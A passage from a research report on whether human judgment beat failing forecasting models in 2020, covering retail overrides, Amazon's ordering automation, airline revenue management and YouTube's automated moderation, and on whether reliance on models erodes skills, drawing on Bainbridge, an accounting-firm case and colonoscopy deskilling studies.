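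If the same pattern held in 2020, planners at clothing chains, who needed to cut their forecasts, had an easier job than grocery planners, who needed to raise theirs. But the usual problem with raising a forecast is that the extra sales never come, and in the early weeks of panic buying they did. Overly optimistic forecasts would have become a problem again once customers' cupboards were full. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups of planners.

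### Two experiments on profit

Two field experiments found opposite effects of overrides on profitability. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent at a retailer of replacement car parts. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that overrides raised profitability by 4.92 percent in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain.

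One difference is that merchants in the first experiment overrode the tool's decisions, while those in the second changed a demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide how much stock to hold. A merchant who knows that a garage chain is about to start servicing a particular van has information about demand, but may not be good at working out how many brake pads each of 200 stores should hold.

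This may also help explain the result at the online grocer. Its managers could not easily enter what they knew about demand, so they adjusted the safety stock instead. If they expected sales to rise by 100, adding 100 to the forecast would have been a clear correction. Adding 100 to the safety stock produces the same order that day, but the extra 100 remains after the forecast catches up, so the grocer buys for the rise twice.

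In the later experiment, nearly all the net gain in profit came from the products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, divides 17,476 products into ten groups by that margin. The top two groups account for 97 percent of the net gain. In three of the lower groups, overrides reduced profit.

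In both experiments, overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing. They raised profit on these products even in the experiment where overrides reduced profit overall. In the later experiment, they cut the forecast's mean squared error for these products from 5.98 to 2.35, but hardly changed it for established products. One possible reason is that a new car part has a short sales history, while merchants may know which cars need it.

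This conflicts with the result from China, where forecasters did worst on new products. But the forecasters in China worked on products less than six months old, and growth products may have been on sale for longer. The merchants may also have known more about car parts than the forecasters knew about new consumer goods. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

Overrides can also raise profit without making forecasts more accurate. Among established products with high margins, overrides clearly increased profit, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was weaker. An error of ten units affects profit more on an alternator with a large markup than on a cheap bulb, so a merchant who concentrates on alternators may earn more without improving the average forecast. Most of this research counts every forecast equally and could therefore undervalue what people contribute. The grocer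 comparison likewise counts a day out of stock the same for every product, whether toilet paper or radishes.

### What would reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement can be explained by how wrong the model was to begin with. A replacement forecast is better than the model's if it is closer to actual demand. In an ordinary week, the model might forecast 95 when demand is 100, and only a number between 95 and 105 would be better. In the toilet paper example, the moving average gave 175 when customers wanted 400, so anything between 175 and 625 would have been better. A planner who simply guessed "three times as much" would have forecast 525 and been off by 125, compared with the model's 225.

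Kesavan and colleagues work out a version of this for many forecasts at once. Each override changes the forecast by some amount, and these changes add noise of their own. They make the forecasts less noisy overall only if

covariance of the model's errors and the changes < −½ × variance of the changes

To reduce the variance of forecast errors, people must lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, reliably enough to make up for the noise their changes add. They did so in the spare-parts data. The covariance was −2,065 and the variance of the changes was 2,361, so the variance of the forecast errors fell by 1,768.

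The same reasoning suggests that people's advantage in a shock is brief if the formula adapts quickly. In the earlier example, the true spread of errors jumps to 120. After three days, the 30-day window gives 54, so a manager beats it with any estimate between 54 and 186. Smoothing gives 113, so the manager has to land between 113 and 127 to beat it. The grocer's managers should have found it easy to land in the wider range for a couple of weeks. They still did worse over the year, which suggests either that they made large mistakes later, when the rule had adapted, or that sales data made the rule look better than it was.

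People plausibly beat outdated models in the first days or weeks of the 2020 shock, when a rough guess in the right direction was enough. After that, a simple formula fed with recent data was probably the better choice for most products, and people added value mainly where they knew something specific. The evidence about this later period is considerably stronger than the evidence about the first weeks.

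Firms can also use judgment without letting people set the final number. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that buyers in the car-parts business could choose which products to stock and let an algorithm allocate them among stores. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method in which an algorithm learns how much weight to give human judgment. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast directly. But a weight learned in a calm year may be too high or too low in a pandemic.

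During the pandemic, the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev worked with researchers on an alternative to manual corrections. *Calibrating Sales Forecasts in a Pandemic Using Competitive Online Nonparametric Regression* describes an algorithm that uses estimates of future COVID-19 cases to calculate how far to adjust the company's baseline sales forecast. People still had to decide that case numbers mattered, and the algorithm needed some sales data from the pandemic to learn from.

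An online grocer could test whether managers ordered better than the software in the early weeks more easily than most firms, because its website can record what customers looked for and could not buy. The test would need the software's recommended order, the manager's final order and an estimate of unmet demand for every product on every day of March and April 2020. Researchers could then compare the managers' orders each week with the software's recommendations and with a crude alternative, such as ordering whatever sold the day before. Wang and colleagues had the daily orders, but not the original recommendations or the unmet demand.

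## Whether staff still had the skills, tools and time

In 2020, staff could take over from a failing model most easily where they had never stopped making the decision themselves. Beyond that, the evidence is patchy and consists mostly of testimony from managers, former employees and software vendors. No published study seems to have tested whether buyers or analysts could still do the work unaided that spring, or counted the hours they had for it.

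### Skill: the stylists who kept choosing

At Stitch Fix, sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes surged 350 percent in a single quarter. Pressman reports that the recommendation algorithms had not caught up with what customers wanted, so the stylists had to anticipate it better themselves. They had practice because their daily job was to accept or reject recommendations for particular customers. A stylist who knew that a client now worked from home could reject a recommended blazer, using the same screen and authority as in February.

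This is one executive's account at a public event, and she gave no figures for how well the stylists did. A fair test would compare how many items customers kept when stylists followed the algorithm with how many they kept when stylists departed from it.

### Skill: the buyers who had stopped ordering

Amazon had spent years taking similar decisions away from its staff. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a product to buy, negotiate the price and choose which warehouses should receive it. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, describes how software took over. From 2012, a team of machine learning scientists tested forecasting formulas by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with the staff's decisions. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20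 million. Once the forecasts were good enough, the company showed them to the vendor managers as advice.

In 2015 Amazon named the program "Hands off the Wheel", and executives set targets for the share of staff actions that the software should handle alone. At first, managers could easily increase an order when they heard that a brand was planning an advertising campaign. Later, staff had to justify overriding the software, and some changes needed a senior manager's approval, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018).

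Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager at Amazon from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that she used to spend much of her time before a big holiday thinking about what to order, until management took that task away too. Of all ordinary retail work, holiday buying is probably the most like buying for a lockdown, because the buyer has to judge how far demand will depart from recent weeks. Amazon's staff were losing practice in a skill that would have been useful in March 2020. Kwon still did not think the company had made a mistake, and told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model".

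Amazon still employed some people with the skills. Many vendor managers had moved to other jobs there, according to another excerpt in TheWrap, and Amazon describes the program as a way to free people to build new products. But a former buyer who had spent four years on a different product would have been out of practice, and there is no public account of Amazon calling any former buyers back.

### How Amazon set priorities by hand

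In February 2020, before the virus had spread widely in the United States, Amazon worried about factory closures in China and placed what it called "off-cycle orders", outside its regular schedule of automated purchases. *When you click to buy on Amazon* (2020), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, cites two former Amazon employees on how this worked. Fahim Naim, who had managed inventory at Amazon and now advised brands that sold there, said the extra orders went to his clients that sold more than $10 million a year on the site and listed China as their source. Guru Hariharan, who founded a startup whose automation tools are used by major brands, said Amazon's algorithms were ordering six to eight weeks' supply of Chinese-made goods instead of two or three.

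For a product that sells 1,000 units a week, that change would raise the target from 2,000 or 3,000 units to between 6,000 and 8,000. Both descriptions sound like an overlay. A few people probably chose the criteria, and software then worked out the individual orders.

The best-known intervention came on March 17, when Amazon told American sellers that its warehouses would stop accepting nonessential goods until April 5. It wanted the space for household staples and medical supplies, which were running out, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amazon warehouses will receive only vital supplies in the U.S. and Europe* (2020). The Markup's *Amazon's Shifting Definition of What Is "Essential"* (2020) lists the six categories that covered most of the goods Amazon would still take: baby products, health and household, beauty and personal care, grocery, industrial and scientific, and pet supplies.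 Amazon's own buying also changed suddenly. In a March 18 survey with 68 responses, reported in Cleveland Research's *Amazon Food and Consumables Sales Surging* (2020), more than 60 percent of vendors of nonessential goods said their orders from Amazon had dropped dramatically that week.

Amazon's list of six favored categories was quick to write but crude. Perfume fell into one of them, but a laptop for a child's remote lessons did not. On March 27 Amazon began admitting other goods "item-by-item", without explaining how it chose them. If employees judged each item, this would be one of the few known cases in retail of people taking back individual decisions, but a new software rule could have produced the same result.

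Amazon later built a more detailed version of the same judgment into its systems. Its engineers already had a tool for deciding what to stock when warehouse space ran short. Amazon Science's *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic* quotes a scientist who said the tool went from covering perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year to perhaps a dozen countries all year. The team also adapted its software to prioritize goods that customers needed quickly, such as baby food, over those that could wait, such as camera lenses.

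Amazon's managers could still set broad priorities after years of automation. This does not show whether its staff could have set the quantities, a skill they had stopped practicing because of Hands off the Wheel.

### Tools: manual entries and spreadsheets

Most forecasting software let planners replace its forecasts with their own numbers, and they did so constantly. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years and found that it made most of its forecasts by manually overriding the software. In an earlier survey by Fildes and Goodwin, who also wrote that paper, company forecasters changed 67 percent of their statistical forecasts or averaged them with their own. Firms like these needed no special preparation to enter a new number in March 2020.

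Only 44 percent of the surveyed forecasters said they reviewed whether their changes had improved accuracy. In four companies that Fildes, Goodwin and others had studied, planners recorded many of their reasons for changing forecasts in shorthand that nobody else could understand. A planner could therefore have overridden forecasts for years without learning which kinds of override tended to work.

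Some systems let people change only part of the calculation. Buyers at the online grocer that Wang and colleagues studied could change the safety stock setting by hand, but this was the wrong setting for a buyer who mainly knew that sales were about to rise.

The evidence that planners went back to spreadsheets is weak. The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work*, from April 2020, describes retailers' models as ranging from a simple Excel sheet to a custom-built program, so some firms had never left spreadsheets. An unnamed Walmart manager told the reporter that the company's ordering system was changing its recommendations more often and that staff were looking at them more often, but he did not describe anyone working out orders without the system. Companies that replaced their models with moving averages may well have used spreadsheets, since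 a moving average takes only one line to calculate, but no published account seems to describe a large retailer switching its ordering from a model back to a spreadsheet.

### Information and authority

People often need facts that neither the model nor their own company has. Joel Beal, whose company Alloy sells analytics to makers of consumer goods, told The Verge about a client whose sales at a major retailer rose 40 percent in March. The retailer then placed a huge order for April. The client already knew that demand had crashed, warned the retailer, and got the order reduced.

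Even excellent planners at the retailer could have missed this, because the manufacturer had the information. The planners also depended on the manufacturer's goodwill, since a manufacturer short of cash might have kept quiet and shipped the goods.

Amazon had a similar problem on a larger scale because it could not see the supply chains of the independent merchants who supplied about 60 percent of its sales. In February it emailed some of them to ask how far they depended on China, and asked one beauty brand whether it would have enough of its five best-selling products for a summer sale. Small banks that had bought their models from outside suppliers also lacked information, because much of the knowledge of how the models worked stayed with the suppliers.

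Accounts of 2020 rarely describe staff who lacked the authority to overrule a model. The grocer's managers could order more than the software recommended, a hospital committee could switch off its alerts, and bank executives could move their cut-offs. But such cases could easily have gone unreported, because an employee who saw a bad order and had no permission to stop it would have had little opportunity to tell a journalist. Amazon had restricted overrides before the pandemic, and it is not publicly known whether it relaxed those rules for individual managers in 2020.

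### Airlines went back to manual forecasts

Airlines provide the clearest report of a return to human forecasting in any industry. An airline's revenue management system forecasts how many people will book each flight at each fare, and holds back some seats for passengers who book late and pay more. Analysts oversee the system, and a diagram of the process in United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022) still shows them beside the automated systems.

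Before the pandemic, airline revenue managers seldom had to intervene. According to an opinion piece in Travel Weekly, a British trade publication, the systems typically ran 90 to 95 percent of flights without human involvement, and companies often did not replace experienced revenue managers. When bookings collapsed, many airlines "initially reverted to a manual process for forecasting demand" or began using data on what people were searching for, according to INFORMS (2021), a professional society for operations research.

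The collapse in air travel probably made manual work more manageable for airlines. Suppose an airline has 1,000 flights a day and its analysts normally handle 50 to 100 of them. If it cuts the schedule to 200, handling every flight manually is only two to four times their usual work. Many of the decisions also become easier. Holding back seats for late bookers makes sense only if the plane might fill up, and a plane with 180 seats and 40 bookings probably won't. Grocery buyers, by contrast, faced higher demand and had just as many products to manage.

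Staffing cuts could have canceled out this advantage. If the airline in the example had furloughed half its analysts, each remaining analyst would have had four to eight times the usual work. It is plausible that airlines furloughed revenue analysts just as the forecasts failed, but there seems to be no published count of how many they furloughed or kept.

Airlines also needed software that would not keep changing while analysts corrected it. Amadeus sells a revenue management system that normally learns from departed flights, then adjusts each forecast using live sales. Amadeus says that during the shutdown it froze the record of departed flights at its pre-pandemic state so that analysts could control their flights by intervening manually.

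Freezing the history keeps the system's error stable, so an analyst's correction remains valid. Suppose the system expects 100 bookings on a flight, and an analyst who thinks demand is at 30 percent of normal enters a cut of 70 percent, which brings the forecast to 30. If the system keeps learning from empty flights, its own estimate might drop to 60 over the next few weeks. The same cut would then give 18, and the analyst would have to find and redo every correction. With the history frozen, the system's estimate stays far too high at 100, but the corrected forecast stays at 30.

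The analysts' corrections may not have been any good. The consultancy BCG warned during the crisis that neither revenue management systems nor analysts could make reliable recommendations. The systems tended to cut prices when demand fell, but lower fares do little to attract people who are afraid to fly. The analysts tended to favor selling more tickets over protecting prices, which could start a price war. Both had learned from a travel market that no longer existed. Even twenty years' experience of how business travelers respond to fares was out of date, although analysts could at least follow news such as border closures.

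Airlines soon started looking for better software. Skift (2020) reported that Alaska Airlines had a new Amadeus system running by September 2020 and had deliberately loaded only a limited amount of past data into it. In Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up*, Judson Rollins, a consultant and former revenue manager at Air New Zealand, said that people at ten airlines had told him their carriers were pursuing other systems.

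### Time: the slack explanation

Wang and colleagues think a shortage of time helps explain why the grocer's managers relied more on their own judgment in 2020, even though their orders did worse than the software's rule would have. In their theory, a disruption reduces slack, the spare time of the people who use an algorithm and the people who develop it. Colleagues fall ill, quarantine or look after their families, and those still at work spend their days on emergencies. Developers then cannot adapt the algorithm or train anyone to use it, and users cannot learn enough about it to tell whether it still suits the conditions. Users rely on their impressions instead, and in a crisis they are likely to think the algorithm is unsuitable.

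For example, a manager with a free hour could have compared the last two weeks' forecast errors for oat milk with the safety stock the software recommended. If the safety stock was in line with the errors, the manager had no reason to change it. A manager covering for two absent colleagues would have skipped the comparison and perhaps tripled the safety stock as a precaution.

The researchers developed this explanation from interviews and earlier studies, and they acknowledge that many of its links are only theoretical. They did not measure the managers' hours or absences. They leave open whether ignoring the algorithm does harm, since that depends on how well the algorithm fits the new conditions.

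Overriding a recommendation also takes time, so an exhausted manager might accept whatever the software suggests. A shortage of time can explain the overrides only if raising a number is much quicker than checking it, which is plausible where typing one figure changes the order. Volatile conditions could also have made managers distrust the software even if they had plenty of time. Staff rosters could help separate these causes. If managers overrode more recommendations on days when more colleagues were absent, and the forecasts were no worse on those days, a shortage of time would be the more likely reason.

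### YouTube sent its reviewers home

YouTube had the opposite problem in March 2020, when it had fewer people available to review videos. Normally, software finds videos that may break the site's rules, and human reviewers decide what to do with them. YouTube announced that it was reducing staff in its offices and that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review.

The reviewers still had the skill and authority to decide, but they lacked a suitable place to work. They normally worked in offices set up for the purpose, and The Verge explains that doing the job elsewhere risked exposing users' data and disturbing videos. Planners who counted only trained staff would have overlooked this problem.

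YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check. Limiting removals would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. The company accepted the lowest accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

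| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | about 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 | about 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |

Tubefilter (2020) reported the removal figures for 2020, and MyJoyOnline reported the appeal counts, both using YouTube's own data. About 41,000 is 25 percent of the appeals in that quarter. Google (2022), YouTube's owner, published the later numbers. YouTube described the increase in removals as "more than double", but by these figures removals rose 87 percent.

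Reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals less than doubled, so the software clearly made more mistakes when acting alone. This doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong, because creators appealed against fewer than 3 percent of them, and those who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't. Some wrongful removals must also have gone unchallenged. YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review, so creators had less reason to appeal.

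YouTube put extra staff on appeals, so people were now checking removals afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. This took far less labor, because reviewers had about 325,000 appeals to consider in the second quarter of 2020, whereas in a normal quarter they cleared millions of videos that the software had wrongly flagged. But creators' videos stayed offline until somebody reviewed them. Appeals also catch only wrongful removals, not harmful videos that the software missed.

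By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter. YouTube also needed reviewers to keep its software working, because the software is trained on their decisions. Two years later, the share of appeals that succeeded was much lower than it had been even before the pandemic. The reviewers' return may partly explain this, but the software had also had two more years to improve.

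## Whether relying on models wears away the ability to work without them

Stitch Fix's stylists had never stopped choosing clothes, while Amazon's vendor managers had handed most of their ordering to software years before the pandemic. If people lose skills they don't practise, Amazon had less human skill to rely on in March 2020 than Stitch Fix did. There are good reasons to expect such a loss, and it seems to have happened at one well-described firm. But the best measurements come from medicine and conflict with each other, and no published study seems to have measured the loss in buyers, planners or loan underwriters.

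### How a firm could lose the ability

The erosion reading depends on the claim that relying on models weakens a firm's fallback. That could happen in five steps, without anyone making an obvious mistake:

1. People keep a skill by using it.
2. A model that makes the decision takes away the occasions for using it.
3. Experienced staff leave, and their successors never learn to make the decision unaided.
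4. Managers cut the tools and staff for manual work, because in a normal year they look idle.
5. The model's good results hide the loss until the model fails.

Most of the thinking on this question goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator watched, ready to take over. An experienced operator could move the process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshot and had to correct. Since such skills fade without use, an expert who had spent years watching the computer might handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute for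 practice.

Bainbridge's central irony is that automation leaves people with the hardest cases. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough, and the operator does the rest. Something has usually gone wrong when the operator has to take over, so the job calls for more skill than usual from somebody who has had little practice. Similarly, if a model orders toilet paper in ordinary weeks, the buyer has to take over in a lockdown, when demand is harder to predict.

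Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A buyer who has not placed an order for months may still know how to place one, but not which supplier has been delivering less than was ordered.

She also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations might not have. A firm can lose the ability to work without a model this way even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 15 percent of a retailer's buyers leave each year, and their replacements only work with the model. After five years, 44 percent of the team would have ordered by hand (0.85⁵), and after ten years only 20 percent would have.

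Managers may cut manual capacity further. Before 2020, some airlines often did not replace experienced revenue managers, and there was little visible need for them while software handled nearly every flight. A firm might even stop training people for work that machines don't yet do but are expected to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment".

The loss is hard to notice because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. In stock ordering, safety stock can similarly hide the errors of a forecast that has started to go wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

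Her paper bases its argument on other people's research and does not establish how quickly skills fade. The control skills she thought most fragile, such as timing, matter little to a buyer, who has hours to decide and can look things up. Buyers would therefore probably lose their ability more slowly than plant operators.

### The accounting firm that lost its software

The closest business case is a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) studied it more fully. The researchers discovered the skill erosion by accident while interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general.

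The work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A business spreads the cost of an asset over several years (depreciation), and the amounts in its accounts can differ from those in its tax returns. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but for tax it deducts €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. The accountant has to record a total difference of €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two, and do the same for every other asset. If nobody keeps track, errors build up and become hard to trace. The law and the tax office offered little practical guidance, so accountants learned mainly by doing the work.

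In 2008, AccComp bought specialized software for this. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software did the calculations and filled in a copy of the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask.

AccComp took some precautions against losing the skill. The software could show explanations of its calculations, and the firm appointed one accountant as its "key user", who went on outside courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One often stopped listening during the internal training because the software would apply any new rule anyway. Another answered the tax office's questions by pasting in the software's text. The accountants stopped checking reports for which they were legally responsible. Managers saw faster work and few errors, so they only encouraged the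 other accountants to take outside training and never tested their knowledge.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Because the software was reliable, the accountants paid less attention to the work and their skills declined. The work then seemed harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. The firm's managers were in a similar circle, since good results gave them no reason to insist on training.

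In 2015, management decided to replace the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The key user was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards. The remaining accountants had asked for certain features in the new system but could not list everything the old one did. According to one of them, the planners left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences, which they took for a "luxury feature".

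Some months after the change, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. The accountants had not been allocating the differences, because some did not know they had to. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the company that made the old software, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

The accountants then relearned the work. They could still open old client records in the discontinued software, so they compared its results with their own calculations to work out what it had done. They studied the tax rules, consulted colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. The firm held workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving.

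A grocer whose forecasts fail in a lockdown does not have two years to recover. AccComp also had help from the software company's consultants, who still knew how to do the work but could not have helped every client if all of them had lost their software in the same month. And the tax rules were written down, whereas nobody in March 2020 had a written guide to forecasting demand in a pandemic.

The case supports the argument about hidden loss, but it has limits. The software followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning. It also had not failed, so AccComp was more like the retailers that lost working systems to cyberattacks in 2025 than like a firm with a bad forecast. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before the software arrived or while they were using it.

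Some of the trouble might have occurred even if no one had lost any skill, because manual work takes longer even for an expert. One accountant in the first report had never done this work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. The result for AccComp was the same as if she had forgotten how, but retraining someone who is out of practice is presumably easier than teaching someone from scratch.

### Doctors who worked without AI after getting used to it

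The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors do this partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to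 the system.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years' experience on average.

The result may reflect something else that changed between the two periods. The days on which the AI ran were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after it arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

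Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27 percent lower in that period before adjusting for age and sex, and 31 percent lower after. But the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred, so patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. A comparison with similar centers that had no AI during the same months would have helped, but the study did not include one.

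If the fall is real, the doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to having the AI mark suspicious spots. That seems more plausible than a loss of skill in the usual sense, because a doctor with 27 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Less careful searching would still harm patients, but a habit of attention might return faster than lost knowledge. The doctors seem to have missed mainly less advanced growths, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

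A newer trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is easier to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory test. Because the measures differ, the percentages in the table are comparable only within a row.

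| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the change from before AI to afterwards was small enough to be due to chance, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. At the lower end of its confidence interval, their rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

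The two studies may also have measured different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians gave it up entirely and knew they would be working without it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both studies, is well placed to run one that tells these explanations apart.

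### Newcomers who learn with AI

The Norwegian trial also bears on the claim that newcomers never learn the unaided skill. Its seven inexperienced doctors had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues expected AI to teach them to find more polyps, and expected the improvement to last after they stopped using it. The doctors did find more while using the AI, and afterwards their detection rate was still 4.4 points higher than at the start. But this was mostly because doctors with high detection rates did more of the examinations in the last phase, when three of the others did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations. After adjustment for differences between doctors and patients, the improvement almost disappeared.

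The AI raised the newcomers' results without making them measurably better at working alone. They got no worse either, but the last phase fell on average almost two years after they joined the trial, and doctors at that stage of their careers might have been expected to improve. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI held them back.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They compared the independent work of six doctors and found better quality measures in those who had learned with AI than in those who had learned without it. With only six doctors, differences in talent could easily produce this result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also calls the findings of another colonoscopy study reassuring.

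AI may help people learn when it highlights something and they can see why. A colonoscopy system marks a polyp, and the doctor then looks at it. AccComp's software produced a finished tax form, so a new accountant could submit it without learning how any figure was calculated. Automated ordering is usually more like the tax software. A buyer who sees an order for 116 cartons cannot tell from the number whether the system predicted high sales or a late delivery.

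### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars no longer need. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. AccComp's accounting manager valued the knowledge his team had regained, but he also said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the right choice.

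People may also gain new skills as they lose old ones. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research by Orellana, who found that where a system did much of the work, employees knew less about the task but more about the system, and their performance came to depend mainly on their knowledge of the system. They also cite a study of company-wide planning software that found no deskilling.

The events of 2020 give this argument some support. Instacart had far too many items for people to take over from its model, so the skill worth keeping was repairing the model. The same is probably true of DoorDash's thousands of daily forecasts.

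But supervising a system may require more knowledge of the work than supervisors realize. Bainbridge pointed out that someone monitoring a system needs to know what correct behavior looks like. AccComp's accountants could operate their software well but could not say what its replacement had to do. A planner with no feel for ordinary sales might likewise accept a forecast of zero for a shop that is about to reopen.

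Whether a firm should keep a manual skill depends on what would happen without it. A retailer that can repeat yesterday's order for two weeks while engineers repair the model may not need buyers who can set every order quantity themselves. A firm whose staff are responsible for each decision, as accountants are for a tax return, has a stronger reason to keep the skill, even if the software almost never fails.

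### Rehearsal

To preserve skills worth keeping, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. Operators at one automated plant apparently wanted the practice, or at least the control. She writes that managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

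The hypothetical wholesaler with six buyers and 6,000 products could do this with little staff time. Each day, each buyer would write down an order for each of 20 products before seeing the model's number. At two minutes a product, that takes 40 minutes per buyer, or four hours a day for the whole team, which is half a full-time job. Together they would cover 120 products a day and the whole range in ten weeks. The firm could still send the model's orders to suppliers, so a buyer's mistake would not affect what it bought.

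The buyers would also need to find out how their orders would have turned out. Bainbridge argued that people learn from the results of their actions, so writing down numbers without checking them later would teach the buyers very little.

This would keep buyers in practice at ordinary ordering, but they would need different practice for a shock. Bainbridge acknowledged that no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies and giving people practice with rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. A retailer could take sales records from a past hurricane or supplier failure, remove the dates and product names, and have buyers place orders day by day as demand changes. They would learn how long to trust old data and when to stop raising an order, which they would also need to judge in a lockdown.

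In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI in the months after it was introduced (648 without it and 734 with it). If the AI really caused their detection rate to fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice may preserve knowledge better than it preserves the habit of looking carefully.

Practicing manual ordering would not have solved the wholesaler's shortage of time either, because six buyers, however skilled, could still order only a fraction of the product range by hand each day.

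### Why 2020 cannot show erosion

Showing that automation made a firm's buyers worse at ordering would require a record of how well they ordered before the automation. It would also require a comparison with similar buyers who kept ordering by hand, because the pandemic made the job harder for everyone. No published account of 2020 provides both.

Suppose a retailer has two distribution centers and automates ordering at one of them in 2016. In 2015 and again in April 2020, buyers at both centers set orders without help, and the retailer measures how far those orders are from actual demand. The figures are invented.

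| Center | Average error, 2015 | Average error, April 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated in 2016 | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
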